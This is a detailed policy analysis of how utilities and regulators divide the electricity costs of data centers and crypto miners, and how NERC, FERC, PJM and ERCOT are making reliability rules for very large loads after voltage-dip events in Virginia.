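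Each side in a rate case tends to sponsor a study that favors it. Martin and Peskoe quote a pioneer of utility economics on the "notorious disagreements among the experts" over the right method for dividing costs, and they say courts are unlikely to overturn a commission's choice. A commission that wants to please households or a large employer can often do so by finding one expert more credible than another.

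### When a newcomer lowers other customers' bills

Suppose a utility's existing customers have a combined peak of 900 MW and pay $100 million a year. A new customer wants 300 MW, which will add $60 million a year in costs. If the utility allocates the whole $160 million by peak demand, the new customer pays a quarter of it, or $40 million. Existing customers pay $120 million, which is $20 million more than before for the same service. If the added cost were only $20 million, the total would be $120 million, and existing customers' share would fall to $90 million.

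More generally, let existing customers have peak demand P and cost C, and let the newcomer add peak demand p and cost c. Then:

Existing customers' new bill = (C + c) × P / (P + p)

Growth lowers other customers' bills only when the newcomer adds less cost per megawatt than the existing average (c/p < C/P). Here the average is about $111,000 per megawatt. The newcomer adds $200,000 per megawatt in the expensive case and about $67,000 in the cheap one. Other customers' bills would stay the same if it added $33.3 million in total.

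A regulator doesn't have to spread the cost this way. It could charge the newcomer for its own upgrade, or for whichever is higher, the upgrade or an average share:

| Rule | Existing customers pay if new cost is $60 million | Existing customers pay if new cost is $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Spread all costs by peak demand | $120 million | $90 million |
| Newcomer pays only the new cost | $100 million | $100 million |
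| Newcomer pays the higher amount | $100 million | $90 million |

The "higher amount" rule looks best for existing customers, but newcomers can fairly object that a thousand families who move into the area also add to the peak, and the utility charges them the average rate. Charging the full cost of an upgrade to whoever applied last is also somewhat arbitrary if everyone's demand was growing. The best answer is that data centers differ in practice because, as Martin and Peskoe argue, the utility can identify the customer that needs the new equipment, and that customer can afford it.

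It can be hard to identify which equipment a new customer should pay for. A line that runs only to one data center serves only that customer, but a larger transformer 50 miles away may also benefit others. Utilities often divide the cost at the point where the new line meets the existing grid. Under a contract that FERC approved in December 2024, a data center served by the utility AES pays immediately for the facilities that connect it, while AES plans to recover the cost of upgrading the existing network from all its customers.

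### The Northwest's bargain of 1980

In the Northwest Power Act of 1980, Congress itself decided how to divide such costs and made the large customers pay more. Households served by public utilities had access to cheap hydropower from the Bonneville Power Administration (BPA), while those served by investor-owned utilities generally paid more. To address this difference, the act set up a "residential exchange", in which BPA traded its low-cost power for an equal amount of the investor-owned utilities' more expensive power.

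Suppose a utility's own power costs $40 a megawatt-hour and BPA charges $25. The utility sells BPA a million megawatt-hours at $40, buys the same amount back at $25, and passes the $15 million difference on to homes and small farms. The exchange was meant to give all such customers in the region about the same rate per kilowatt-hour. According to the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, the smelters and other direct-service industries agreed to finance the exchange through a premium in their rates. In return, they got the long-term contracts they had wanted for years.

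No cost-of-service study would have produced the premium the smelters paid, since they had not caused the gap between households' rates. Congress was using the smelters' money to win political support for their contracts. That seems a reasonable trade, and it was at least visible, since BPA did not have to disguise the premium as a cost of serving aluminum plants.

The arrangement was vulnerable because the revenue depended on the smelters continuing to buy from BPA. When they turned to the cheaper wholesale market in 1996 and 1997, BPA cut their supply to about 60 percent of the contracted amount, and in 2001 it cut supply again to 40 percent, or about 1,425 MW. A premium raises less when sales fall, so a region that relies on one industry to hold down household rates must find another source of revenue when that industry shrinks.

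### How a regional power line reaches a household bill

Congress could set the Northwest's cost allocation in one law, but in PJM's territory the cost of a new transmission line is divided in two steps. PJM first divides it among utilities under rules that FERC approves, and each state commission then divides its utilities' shares among classes of customers.

In December 2023 PJM approved $5 billion of transmission projects, which it said were needed because power plants were retiring and data centers were growing, mainly in Virginia. It divided half the cost by each utility's share of regional demand and half by a computer model of who would benefit. PJM assigned about half the total to Virginia's utilities and about 10 percent, or $500 million, to Maryland's. Martin and Peskoe found that Maryland's three investor-owned utilities assign an average of 66 percent of transmission costs to households.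 At that rate, Maryland households would pay for roughly $330 million of the projects, before any return to investors.

Some of that charge is fair, because households benefit from a more reliable grid and data centers did not cause the plant retirements. But the state formulas are based on the assumption that everyone benefits from a new line roughly in proportion to the energy they use, which made more sense when demand was growing everywhere. In a Virginia case from July 2024, the state commission's staff found that a $23 million project probably would not be needed without a new data center, yet households would still pay about half of the cost under the existing tariff.

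The two-stage system also limits what Ohio's minimum payments can do. If AEP builds regional lines for data centers that never arrive, its share of regional demand will not grow as expected, and utilities in other states will pay more of the cost than if the data centers had arrived. Neighboring utilities raised this problem in the Ohio tariff case. A state commission can make a data center pay its own utility, but it cannot send that money to customers in Maryland.

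### Special contracts and secrecy

A utility that signs a special contract with a customer can avoid the class cost-of-service study by telling the commission that the negotiated price covers the cost of serving that customer. If the price doesn't cover it, the utility can ask for higher rates from everyone else in its next rate case, after the contract has taken effect.

Martin and Peskoe reviewed 40 state proceedings on special contracts with data centers. They found that commissions frequently approved the contracts in short orders with little analysis, partly because few opponents took part. A consumer group with a small budget usually prefers to fight a rate case, where the effect on bills is obvious. Commissions also routinely grant utilities' requests to keep the contracts confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate what a deal might cost.

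Because the pricing formula in Ormet's Ohio case was disclosed, opponents could calculate what other customers might have to pay. If the formula had been secret, the commission would have had to rely on its own staff to find the problem.

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep their electricity contracts secret. A data center's contract can reveal its expansion plans to competitors, and if a utility publishes a discount, other customers will ask for it. But a commission can give the full contract to the state's consumer advocate under a confidentiality agreement, and it can publish the contract's length, minimum payment and method of calculating costs without revealing much about the customer's business.

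The clearest evidence that a utility planned to shift costs comes from a lawsuit against Duke Energy, not from a regulator. Duke was losing business to a more efficient power plant developer and offered a large customer a new contract with a $325 million discount. The developer sued under antitrust law, and internal Duke documents that came out in court described a plan to "shift the cost of the discount" to other customers. The customer was apparently one of the non-profit utilities that Duke supplied, so the case shows what a utility may be willing to do but is weak evidence of how often data centers benefit.

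Martin and Peskoe do not estimate how much money special contracts have shifted, and secrecy makes an estimate nearly impossible. They acknowledge that a utility could also overcharge a data center to help other customers, though they doubt this would attract many data centers. Their remedies include clearer standards for reviewing special contracts and moving new data centers onto published tariffs. By contrast, Kansas lets its commission approve a special rate for reasons such as jobs and tax revenue, and Mississippi has removed its commission's authority to review contracts between utilities and data centers.

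A utility that can connect a data center quickly probably also has little need to offer a discount. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) notes that the trade press consistently describes speed of connection as the main factor in where data centers go. Power is also a small part of their costs.

### What happened to past bills

The strongest claim that a new industry raised other people's bills comes from upstate New York. *When cryptomining comes to town* (Benetton, Compiani and Morse, 2023) uses monthly data on electricity use and local wholesale prices in towns there. Because electricity prices and demand affect each other, the study relies on changes in the price of Bitcoin. A higher Bitcoin price gives miners, but not ordinary households, a reason to use more power.

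They found that a 10 percent rise in the price of Bitcoin was associated with a rise of about 1.4 percent in the wholesale power price. From this they estimated that mining cost the average household $88 a year and the average small business $168, or $204 million for all households and $92 million for all small businesses. Towns with mines collected almost $40 million in additional revenue, which offset about 14 percent of these costs. Power producers received up to $415 million in extra revenue.

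These totals are probably too high. Bitcoin's price rose from about $600 in 2016 to $7,500 in 2018, which by the study's estimate would have raised wholesale electricity prices by about 44 percent. That is a large effect for an industry that the researchers could locate in only 15 communities, even on a grid where local demand affects prices elsewhere. Bitcoin's price also peaked during a particularly cold winter. The main estimates control for temperature but not for the price of natural gas, which can rise sharply in cold weather and raise electricity prices.

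The evidence from the city of Plattsburgh is more convincing, though smaller in scale. Electricity use by its businesses rose almost 150 percent in January 2018, while use in the neighboring town of Peru followed its normal seasonal pattern. Plattsburgh had to buy extra power at higher prices, and mining contributed to a nearly $10 increase in that month's residential bills. The city then passed an 18-month moratorium.

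Benetton and colleagues also looked at China, where provinces fixed electricity prices, so a shortage could not raise bills. After miners arrived in a city, annual investment in fixed assets fell by 19 percent and wages by 10 percent, which the researchers interpret as mining crowding out other businesses. A regulator that freezes household rates may therefore keep the cost of a new industry out of bills while the local economy still bears it through lower investment and wages.

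Watten and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about American data centers. They studied 48 states from 2015 to 2024 and estimated that each 10 percent increase in a state's data-center capacity lowered average residential rates by about 0.4 percent. To isolate the effect of data centers from other influences on rates, they used the length of the interstate highways planned for each state in 1947. Data centers tend to be built near fiber-optic cables, which tend to follow highways, and the 1947 planners did not choose routes based on today's electricity prices.

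The highway plan never changes, so the method compares states with one another instead of following each state over time. States with more planned highways may differ in other ways that affect electricity prices, even after the study adjusts for population and economic output. When the researchers followed the same states over time without using the highway plan, the effect was close to zero. They also say data centers cut rates by 6 percent between 2019 and 2024, but their separate estimate for those years implies a cut of about 3 percent. The study is good evidence that data centers did not generally raise household rates before 2025, and weaker evidence that they lowered them. Two of its three authors work for EPRI, the electric industry's research institute.

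Other research roughly agrees. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that states with growing demand tended to have smaller price increases. That pattern alone doesn't show that growth keeps prices down, because high prices also drive customers away. *Impact of Data Center Load Growth on Retail Electricity Prices* (Wiser, 2025), a presentation by one of the laboratory's researchers, summarizes the likely effect as "It could go either way". E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) found a similar pattern and notes that the PJM region is an exception in the laboratory's recent results. It also cites a Georgia Tech working paper that found retail rates rose slightly on average after a county got its first data center.

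### PJM's capacity auctions

PJM may be an exception because its spare capacity has run out. To make sure enough plants will be available, it holds auctions in which power plants offer capacity for a future year. Every selected plant receives the same price, so when additional demand forces PJM to accept a more expensive offer, customers pay more for all the capacity PJM buys in that auction.

PJM's capacity price rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for the year beginning in June 2024 to $269.92 for the following year, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). It rose to $329.17 and then $333.44 in the next two auctions, and would have gone higher without a temporary cap that PJM set in coordination with the region's governors. In the July 2026 auction, for the year beginning in June 2028, the price reached that year's slightly lower cap of $325.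 At that price, the 138,318 MW of capacity that PJM bought will cost $16.4 billion.

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, estimates how much of this cost comes from data centers by comparing the auction with a version that excludes them. Its latest estimate is $6.3 billion, or 38 percent of the total, according to BTW Media. For the last four auctions combined, the estimate is $29.4 billion of $63.6 billion, or 46 percent.

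Data centers buy capacity too, so they pay part of the $6.3 billion themselves, and most of the increase goes to the owners of power plants. These numbers therefore do not measure how much money moved from households to data centers. PJM (2026) also points out that the auction total overstates what customers pay, because some utilities own plants or have separate contracts that protect them from the auction price. Capacity is also only one part of the cost of power. Howland's *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* (2026) reports that, by the monitor's figures, data centers accounted for 9 percent of total wholesale costs. Those total costs had reached $56.7 billion so far that year, 46 percent more than a year earlier.

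The monitor attributed $6.5 billion of the previous auction's costs to data centers, including about $6.2 billion to ones not yet built, Utility Dive reported. Inflated forecasts of the kind manufacturers complained about in Ohio therefore cost customers money even if the utility never builds anything. Minimum payments don't help here, because the companies that would owe them may never sign a contract.

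High prices have so far brought very little new supply, so customers are mostly paying existing plants more for capacity those plants already had. Only about 525 MW of new or upgraded capacity cleared the July auction, according to Power Magazine, while the peak demand forecast rose by about 2,000 MW. New Jersey's investigators say investors are wary because they don't know how many data centers will arrive or how PJM will change its rules. High prices could still be worthwhile if they led companies to build plants, since more supply would eventually bring prices down.

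The monitor wants new data centers either to bring their own generation or to pay for it through separate 15-year contracts. The rule that newcomers pay would then cover power plants as well as lines. In November 2026 the monitor and state ratepayer advocates asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it had removed data centers from the forecast, according to Howland's *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (2026). They said going ahead would threaten reliability and could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily.

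### Why past bills are a poor guide to future ones

The national study and the monitor's estimates can both be right, because Watten and colleagues used retail rates through 2024 and the first very high capacity price took effect in June 2025. Retail rates also respond slowly to wholesale prices, especially where a utility owns its plants. Before 2025, many utilities had spare capacity and could add a data center for less than their average cost. Those data centers were like the newcomer in the example that added $20 million. Plattsburgh had already used up its cheap power by 2018, so its miners were more like the newcomer that added $60 million.

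Even Watten and colleagues expect the effect could reverse. They cite a backlog of orders for gas turbines, shortages of transformers and higher costs for solar equipment, any of which can make new capacity more expensive than existing capacity. They suggest that if these shortages are temporary, regulators could delay connecting new data centers or charge them the inflated cost.

In 2024 JLARC, the Virginia legislature's audit body, concluded that data centers were paying their full share of costs under existing rates, but that continued growth would probably raise costs for everyone. It estimated that a typical household served by Dominion could pay an extra $14 to $37 a month by 2040, not counting inflation. An accurate cost-of-service study would not prevent this. It can divide the cost of an expensive new plant fairly, but if everyone pays the same market price for energy, a shortage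 raises that price for households too.

Tech Xplore (2026) reported that researchers at North Carolina State University and three other universities expect data centers and cryptocurrency mining to raise power costs by 6 to 29 percent nationally by 2030, and by as much as 57 percent in some places. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models Texas in more detail, assuming that 371 announced projects, totaling 38.9 GW, will all be running by 2030. In one representative case, household costs rose by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $16 a month for a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Higher wholesale prices accounted for 68 percent of the increase and transmission charges for the rest.

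The increase grew to 1.87 cents when Zhou and colleagues left data centers out of the group that shares transmission costs, and fell to 0.92 cents when they allowed new gas plants near the data centers. In their model, where new power plants were built affected household bills about three times as much as whether data centers helped pay for transmission.

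## Reliability rules for very large customers

A customer that pays its full share of the cost of power plants and lines can still help cause a blackout. Rates recover costs over months and years, but supply and demand on a grid have to match every second. So regulators also need rules for how very large customers behave in an emergency. They have long known how to make factories use less power during a shortage, but they have much less experience with data centers that disconnect without warning.

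### Shortages and sudden losses of load

North American grids use alternating current at 60 cycles a second, or 60 hertz, and the generators on each grid spin in step with that frequency. If customers draw more power than the plants produce, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. A sudden drop in demand speeds the generators up and raises the frequency.

Operators usually have hours or days of warning before a shortage at peak demand, because they can forecast heat waves and cold fronts. They start reserve plants, then ask customers who have agreed to use less to do so, and as a last resort switch off neighborhoods in rotation. A data center makes a shortage more likely if it connects before there are enough plants to supply it.

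If 1,500 MW of computers switch to batteries within a fraction of a second, power plants keep producing electricity that nobody is using. Frequency rises across the whole grid, while voltage rises mostly nearby because the lines are carrying less power. Equipment that protects itself against high voltage may then disconnect, which makes the problem worse. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards for the continent's high-voltage grids. According to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, published in January 2025, planners had prepared for large losses of generation but not for losses of load on this scale.

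### Smelters as an emergency reserve

BPA had the right to cut a quarter of its industrial customers' supply in an emergency, which would have freed about 750 MW in 1995. The smelters also agreed to use more power when BPA's other customers needed little and less when those customers needed a lot. The Northwest Power and Conservation Council says this let the federal system run at a nearly constant output, which made it more efficient. In return, the Northwest Power Act required BPA to account for the value of these reserves when it set the smelters' rates.

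A utility can base such a credit on the cost of the power plant it no longer needs. Suppose a plant that runs only at peak times costs $100,000 a year per megawatt, and a 400 MW smelter lets the utility cut 100 MW of its supply when power is short. The right to make that cut is worth up to $10 million a year. Divided by the 3.5 million megawatt-hours the smelter uses annually, that would justify a credit of about $2.85 per megawatt-hour, an eighth of BPA's standard rate in 1986.

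A smelter can lose part of its supply for a short time without much damage, but the metal in its pots freezes if the outage lasts too long. Interruptible service therefore worked well when a generator failed or an evening was very cold, but it was much less useful during the long energy crisis of 2000 and 2001.

The reserve also shrank with the industry. By 2006, a quarter of BPA's industrial load was only about 75 MW. The closures had freed far more power than that, but public utilities needed it to meet growing demand, and BPA had no similar right to interrupt their supply.

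### Paying miners to stop

A Bitcoin miner can shut down almost completely and lose little except the coins it would have earned. Riot Platforms, which runs one of the large mines at Rockdale, cut its power use by more than 95 percent during peak demand in August 2023. It received a record $31.7 million in credits that month, according to The Block's *Riot compensated $30 million to shut off Texas bitcoin miners in August* (2023).

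Riot earned most of the money by reselling electricity it had bought at a fixed price, not from ERCOT payments. ForkLog's *Riot Platforms earned $31m from Bitcoin-miner outages* reports $24.2 million from the resale and $7.4 million from ERCOT's demand-response programs, which pay customers to be ready to cut their power use. When CNBC reported that Texas had paid Riot the whole sum, the company called the headline inaccurate. In its reply, quoted in No BS Bitcoin's *ERCOT Paid Riot Platforms $7 Million to Shut Down During Heat Wave* (2023), Riot said it had returned more than 84,000 megawatt-hours to the market. If that energy earned the whole $24.2 million, the average price was about $290 a megawatt-hour.

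Riot sold 300 bitcoins that month for $8.6 million, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texan Bitcoin miners profit by using less electricity* (2024). At that price, the 333 bitcoins it mined were worth about $9.5 million, less than a third of its credits. It had mined 410 in July, and the drop of 77 bitcoins was worth only about $2.2 million. Advocates cited in the article want all Texans to have the same chance to profit from using less electricity. A household on a fixed rate that turns off its air conditioner at peak saves only the retail price of the power, however high the wholesale price is. A representative of Bitdeer, another mining company, replied that miners follow the same rules as other industries.

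Riot's resale money resembles the profits Northwest smelters made in 2000 and 2001, but the smelters profited at the expense of BPA's other customers. Riot had a commercial contract with its power supplier (*Riot Produces 362 Bitcoin in September 2023*, 2023), and the supplier had accepted the risk of high prices. The resale right also gave Riot a reason to stop using power when prices were high. A contract that charged Riot the market price would have done the same, though Riot would have saved money instead of being paid.

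The reliability value of the $7.4 million depends on what Riot would have done without it. If market prices would have made Riot shut down anyway, ERCOT got very little for the money. If the payment secured a cut in demand that ERCOT could count on in advance, it may have replaced a more expensive reserve. Critics can also argue that a 500 MW mine that shuts down at peak leaves the grid no better supplied than if nobody had built it. The miners' best answer is that they buy power the rest of the year, which could help pay for plants that everyone can use at peak. But companies would have to build those plants, and miners' short planning horizons make them poor customers to build for.

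Paying data centers to stop computing would cost much more. Epoch AI's figure of $8.5 million a year for a megawatt of AI computing equipment equals about $970 an hour, so an owner who has to leave that equipment idle would lose money at the price Riot received. A data center with backup generators can keep computing, however, so the payment only needs to cover fuel, wear and inconvenience.

### Compulsory cuts

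Texas Senate Bill 6, which set disclosure duties for large loads, also allows compulsory cuts to their power use. The rule for cuts covers new customers of 75 MW or more that connect after 2025, except certain critical industrial and natural gas facilities. Before one of these customers connects, its utility must have a procedure and the equipment to cut the customer's load during rotating outages. In an emergency, ERCOT can also have utilities tell large customers either to run their backup generators or to use less power from the grid. The law requires customers to disclose those generators so that ERCOT can plan for them.

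The law also provides for a voluntary program in which ERCOT pays large customers to use less power. Having both voluntary and mandatory cuts is sensible, because paid cuts can begin before an emergency becomes severe, and mandatory cuts cover the hours when a customer might find it more profitable to keep running. But the rule on equipment for cutting load does not apply to mines and data centers that connected earlier, so grid operators still have less control over them than over new customers.

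The Southwest Power Pool, the grid operator for much of the central United States, has similar powers. Climate Solutions Law, a legal blog, says FERC accepted its rules for "high impact large loads" in January 2026. The rules apply to new or increased loads of at least 10 MW on lines of 69 kilovolts or less, and at least 50 MW on higher-voltage lines. The customer must send hourly forecasts and allow remote disconnection. It also must not change its power use by more than 20 MW a minute, so a 200 MW data center would need at least ten minutes to shut down or return to full power.

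Compulsory cuts are easiest to justify when the customer has its own generators, because a data center can keep working on backup power, while cutting off 200 MW of homes leaves people without heat or air conditioning. Opponents can fairly object that a customer paying for firm service should not have to give it up before others do, and a similar idea met heavy opposition in PJM. Switching to backup power is also dangerous when thousands of machines do it at once and nobody has warned the grid operator.

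### Six voltage dips in Virginia

At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a device that protects a 230-kilovolt line from lightning failed and caused a lasting short circuit. PJM places the event in Dominion's territory in Virginia. The line's circuit breakers cut the power and then automatically tried to restore it, since many faults, such as a branch touching a wire, clear by themselves. This fault was permanent, so each attempt caused another dip in voltage:

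| Dip | Seconds after the first | Duration (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 58 |
| 4 | 21.3 | 50 |
| 5 | 76.2 | 66 |
| 6 | 81.7 | 59 |

Voltage in the area fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal during the dips, which together lasted about a third of a second. About 1,500 MW of data center load left the grid because the data centers' own controls switched to backup power. NERC found that utility equipment had disconnected none of it.

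In a typical data center, batteries take over during a voltage dip and return the load to the grid once the voltage recovers. Some sites instead use a flywheel and a diesel engine, which staff usually have to switch back by hand. Other data centers move to backup power after three dips within about a minute and stay there until someone reconnects them. This third arrangement caused most of the load loss that evening, when about 1,260 MW left the grid at the third dip and did not return for hours.

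Frequency rose to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to return to normal. Voltage reached 7 percent above normal, and operators had to disconnect voltage-support equipment. NERC did not consider either rise dangerous but warned that larger losses of load could be. It also warned that a large block of load returning all at once can upset the balance again.

The utility's breakers and the data centers' controls each worked as intended, but nobody had coordinated them. In POWER's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Amazon Web Services engineer Shalin Savalia argues that the fault was this lack of coordination, not excessive sensitivity. Companies had copied the same designs from one campus to the next, so many sites reacted at once. The timing of the 2024 losses supports his argument. Most of the load would probably have stayed connected if utilities had waited longer between attempts to reclose their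 breakers, or if data centers had set their controls to count more disturbances before disconnecting.

His explanation fits the next large event less well. On July 22, 2026, a mechanical failure took another 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia out of service, and 2,970 MW of data centers switched to backup power. This raised the voltage, which caused a second group of 1,099 MW to disconnect. PJM's total load fell by about 3,800 MW, less than the two groups combined, perhaps because some sites had already reconnected. Reports describe a single fault, which would not have triggered a counter set to three dips. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, blamed settings that made data centers disconnect too early.

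PJM corrected the imbalance within nine minutes, compared with the 30 that NERC's standards allow. The second wave is the most worrying part of the episode, because the first group of data centers to disconnect caused the high voltage that made the next group disconnect. A "ride-through" rule, which requires equipment to stay connected through brief disturbances, therefore has to cover both high and low voltage.

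### How reliability standards became binding

For its first four decades or so, NERC relied on voluntary compliance. On August 14, 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees that a utility had let grow too tall. A software failure had disabled the alarms in the utility's control room, so operators did not realize how weak their system had become. The failures spread until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. NERC already had rules for operating the grid safely but could not fine companies for ignoring them.

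The US–Canadian task force that investigated the blackout recommended mandatory reliability standards with penalties. Congress authorized them in 2005 through section 215 of the Federal Power Act, which has FERC certify one organization to draft and enforce the standards. FERC chose NERC in 2006, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2009 in a case brought by Alcoa.

NERC drafts a standard with engineers from the industry, and FERC approves it or sends it back. FERC can order NERC to address a particular problem by a deadline, but it cannot write the standard itself. Once FERC approves a standard, either body can enforce it in the United States, and the maximum fine is more than $1 million a day for each violation. FERC also approves NERC's budget. Most of the money comes from compulsory charges on companies that supply electricity, so a company cannot withhold its share to punish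 NERC for a strict standard.

This system covered power plants, utilities and grid operators. Data centers were merely their customers, and NERC's standards did not bind them.

### Bringing data centers under the rules

NERC began with recommendations, issuing an alert in September 2025 on how utilities should study and connect large loads. The replies showed that utilities generally lacked adequate procedures, according to the stronger alert NERC issued on May 4, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). That alert was only the third at the highest level in NERC's 58 years, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026).

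Even this alert was not binding. Utilities faced no penalty for failing to take its seven "essential actions". They only had to acknowledge the alert and answer 33 questions by August 3, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC alert moves data centers from emerging risks to planning obligations* (2026). The July event in Virginia came 12 days before that deadline.

FERC was already unwilling to rely on voluntary timetables. *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), which FERC issued on July 16, gave NERC until December 31 to file its first standards for data centers and miners. FERC also told NERC to develop criteria for registering them, which would make enforcement against the companies themselves possible, according to Marshall and Tamborrino's *FERC sets speedy timeline to address data centers’ risks to grid reliability* (2026).

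Meier (2026), in *NERC Computational Load Update*, a presentation by an ERCOT engineer, describes three draft standards:

- The first requires planners to study new computing loads and owners to supply data on how their equipment behaves in a disturbance, with updates at least every 13 months.
- The second requires owners to follow grid operators' instructions and keep a working line of communication with them.
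- The third requires recording equipment and a process for setting the controls that protect each site.

None of them sets a minimum ride-through requirement. They would not by themselves have prevented either Virginia event, though the data should help planners predict the next one. NERC (2026) told its board that planning studies had missed the earlier losses. NERC expects to add ride-through requirements in 2027.

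The drafts apply to sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more. An earlier version of the registration criteria set the thresholds at 20 MW and 60 kilovolts, according to POWER. The higher thresholds spare smaller operators the cost of compliance. But ten 40 MW sites near the same faulty line, which the standards would not cover, could disconnect 400 MW of load at once.

Texas and PJM are moving faster. Texas's utility commission approved ride-through requirements on July 9 that took effect on August 1. On November 16, PJM (2026) asked FERC to approve its own rules for sites of 50 MW or more, starting January 16, 2027. New sites would have to comply before connecting, and existing ones would have at least a year. PJM already serves about 10 GW of these loads and expects up to 30 GW more by 2030. It says the rules would have reduced the effects of the July event if data centers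 had followed them.

The timetable for existing sites may be too short. Savalia says some sites need new software from their suppliers or design changes that take years, and some cannot ride through a disturbance at all. His employer would pay part of the cost of these changes, but he supports better coordination and argues that the alternative is worse for the industry.

Planners can also get information from companies without waiting for a new standard. ERCOT has told them to assume, when a facility's settings are in doubt, that it will disconnect if voltage falls below 75 percent of normal for 20 milliseconds, and will not reconnect. A company that can prove its equipment performs better gets a more favorable study. The assumption is harsh but not unreasonable, since every dip in the 2024 event was deep and long enough to trigger it.

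### An industry that votes on its rules

Before a draft standard reaches FERC, it must pass an industry ballot and win the approval of NERC's board. Voters belong to segments such as transmission owners, power producers and large electricity users. A company and its affiliates get one vote in each segment they belong to, under the rules summarized by NERC (2026). A standard needs a two-thirds weighted vote:

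Weighted vote = (w₁ × f₁ + w₂ × f₂ + … + wₙ × fₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here f is the share of yes votes in a segment and w is the segment's weight, which is normally 1 but lower for segments with very few voters. Suppose 40 of 80 transmission owners and 9 of 10 large users vote yes, and both segments have full weight. The weighted vote is 70 percent and the standard passes, although only 54 percent of all voters supported it. The method prevents the largest group from outvoting everyone else, but it gives companies that belong to several segments more than one chance to block a rule.

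NERC's work on solar, wind and battery plants gives some support to the obvious criticism that companies can delay or weaken standards they will have to obey. These plants had also disconnected during minor disturbances, and in 2023 FERC ordered new standards for them. In January 2024 voters rejected even a definition of the equipment, with 43.82 percent in favor, according to Texas RE, the regional body that enforces NERC's standards in Texas. A revised version passed that April with 67.55 percent, barely above the threshold, while a related definition failed with 61.07 percent. The American Public Power Association reported that the last standards under FERC's order were not due until November 4, 2026.

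A failed ballot can also improve a rule, since the voters include people who run the equipment and know when a requirement won't work. According to Texas RE, the drafting team said members' comments had been constructive. The ballot gives companies considerable power to delay a standard, but NERC's rules let its board step in if the industry keeps rejecting one that FERC has ordered.

The data center standards moved much faster. NERC accepted the request for them on March 18, 2026, under a plan to work "at the speed of risk", according to Texas RE's *Large Load Accelerated Action Plan* (2026). Walton's *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (2026) reports that they had passed their final ballot by mid-October. NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November, according to Patel's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026),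 about eight months after accepting the request.

FERC's deadline probably helped, and so did leaving the hardest requirement for 2027. The voters' interests may have mattered too. Utilities and power producers have good reason to support rules that make data centers supply data and obey instructions, while solar plant owners were voting on obligations for themselves. If so, the quick vote is weak evidence of how NERC would handle a strict standard for its established members.

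NERC needs the industry's approval even to change this process. One set of changes to its manual failed on the first ballot and passed on the second by 183 to 7, according to RTO Insider's *NERC’s Standards Process Changes Pass on Second Ballot*. In October 2026 NERC put a broader overhaul to a vote, which gave companies that benefit from a slow process a say in whether to speed it up.

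## How FERC handled data centers from 2024 to 2026

Besides approving NERC's standards, FERC regulates the terms on which utilities and grid operators provide transmission. This gives it more direct influence over data centers, because every data center on the grid needs transmission. In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to consider national rules for connecting loads above 20 MW. FERC responded in June 2026 with separate orders to six grid operators, and that October it rejected most of a plan from PJM, the largest of them. These decisions are useful evidence of how independent FERC is, because it had started work on data centers before the secretary intervened and then had to decide how far to follow him.

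### Where federal authority ends

The Federal Power Act, which divides authority between FERC and the states, leaves power plants and local distribution to the states along with retail sales. When a data center connects to a high-voltage line, the two levels of government divide the decisions roughly like this:

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Location and construction of the data center | State and local governments |
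| Which companies may sell it power | State |
| Retail price and contract terms | State, in most cases |
| How to study whether the grid can carry the extra power | FERC |
| Transmission and wholesale prices | FERC |
| Division of transmission costs among retail customers | State |

FERC recently extended its role to the rules for studies that determine which upgrades the grid needs before it can serve a data center. It explained its reasoning to PJM in *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026). The cost of the upgrades goes into transmission rates, which FERC regulates, so FERC concluded that the studies directly affect those rates. This matters because in 2016 the Supreme Court approved a reading of the law that limits FERC to practices that directly affect rates.

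The argument is convincing for studies, but it needs a limit, because almost any state decision about a data center affects transmission costs. A state's approval of a 500 MW campus at a remote site may require a new transmission line, but that doesn't give FERC power over land use. FERC limited its claim to the study process and said it did not need to settle its authority over other aspects of connecting large loads.

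FERC also avoided regulating data centers themselves. Utilities buy transmission on behalf of most retail customers, so FERC's rules apply to the utility's transmission service. If FERC wants hourly forecasts of a data center's power use, it can require the utility to supply them, and the utility then has to get them from the data center. This approach let FERC set conditions for large loads without claiming authority over retail sales.

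### Data centers beside power plants

A data center next to a power plant makes the boundary harder to draw. If the data center uses 500 MW and normally gets all of it from the plant, it needs almost nothing from the grid until the plant breaks down. Then the data center must either shut down or suddenly draw 500 MW from the grid. The grid operator has to know which it will do, and someone has to decide how much the data center should pay for a grid it rarely uses.

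The AES contract that FERC approved in December 2024 concerned one data center. On February 20, 2025, FERC opened a much broader case on whether PJM's tariff clearly explained the terms for co-located loads, which are large customers that share a grid connection with a power plant. On December 18, it found the tariff unjust and unreasonable because the terms were not clear enough for developers to work out which arrangements PJM allowed or what steps they had to take.

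FERC ordered PJM to add three transmission services to its ordinary one. With "firm" service, the operator plans the grid so that it can reliably deliver the power. With "non-firm" service, it can interrupt delivery when the grid is short of capacity. If the 500 MW data center could limit itself to 100 MW from the grid, its choices would be:

| Service | What the data center could take from the grid |
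|---|---|
| Ordinary network service | 500 MW, firm, once the necessary upgrades are complete |
| Interim service | Up to 500 MW, non-firm, while utilities build the upgrades |
| Firm contract demand | 100 MW, firm |
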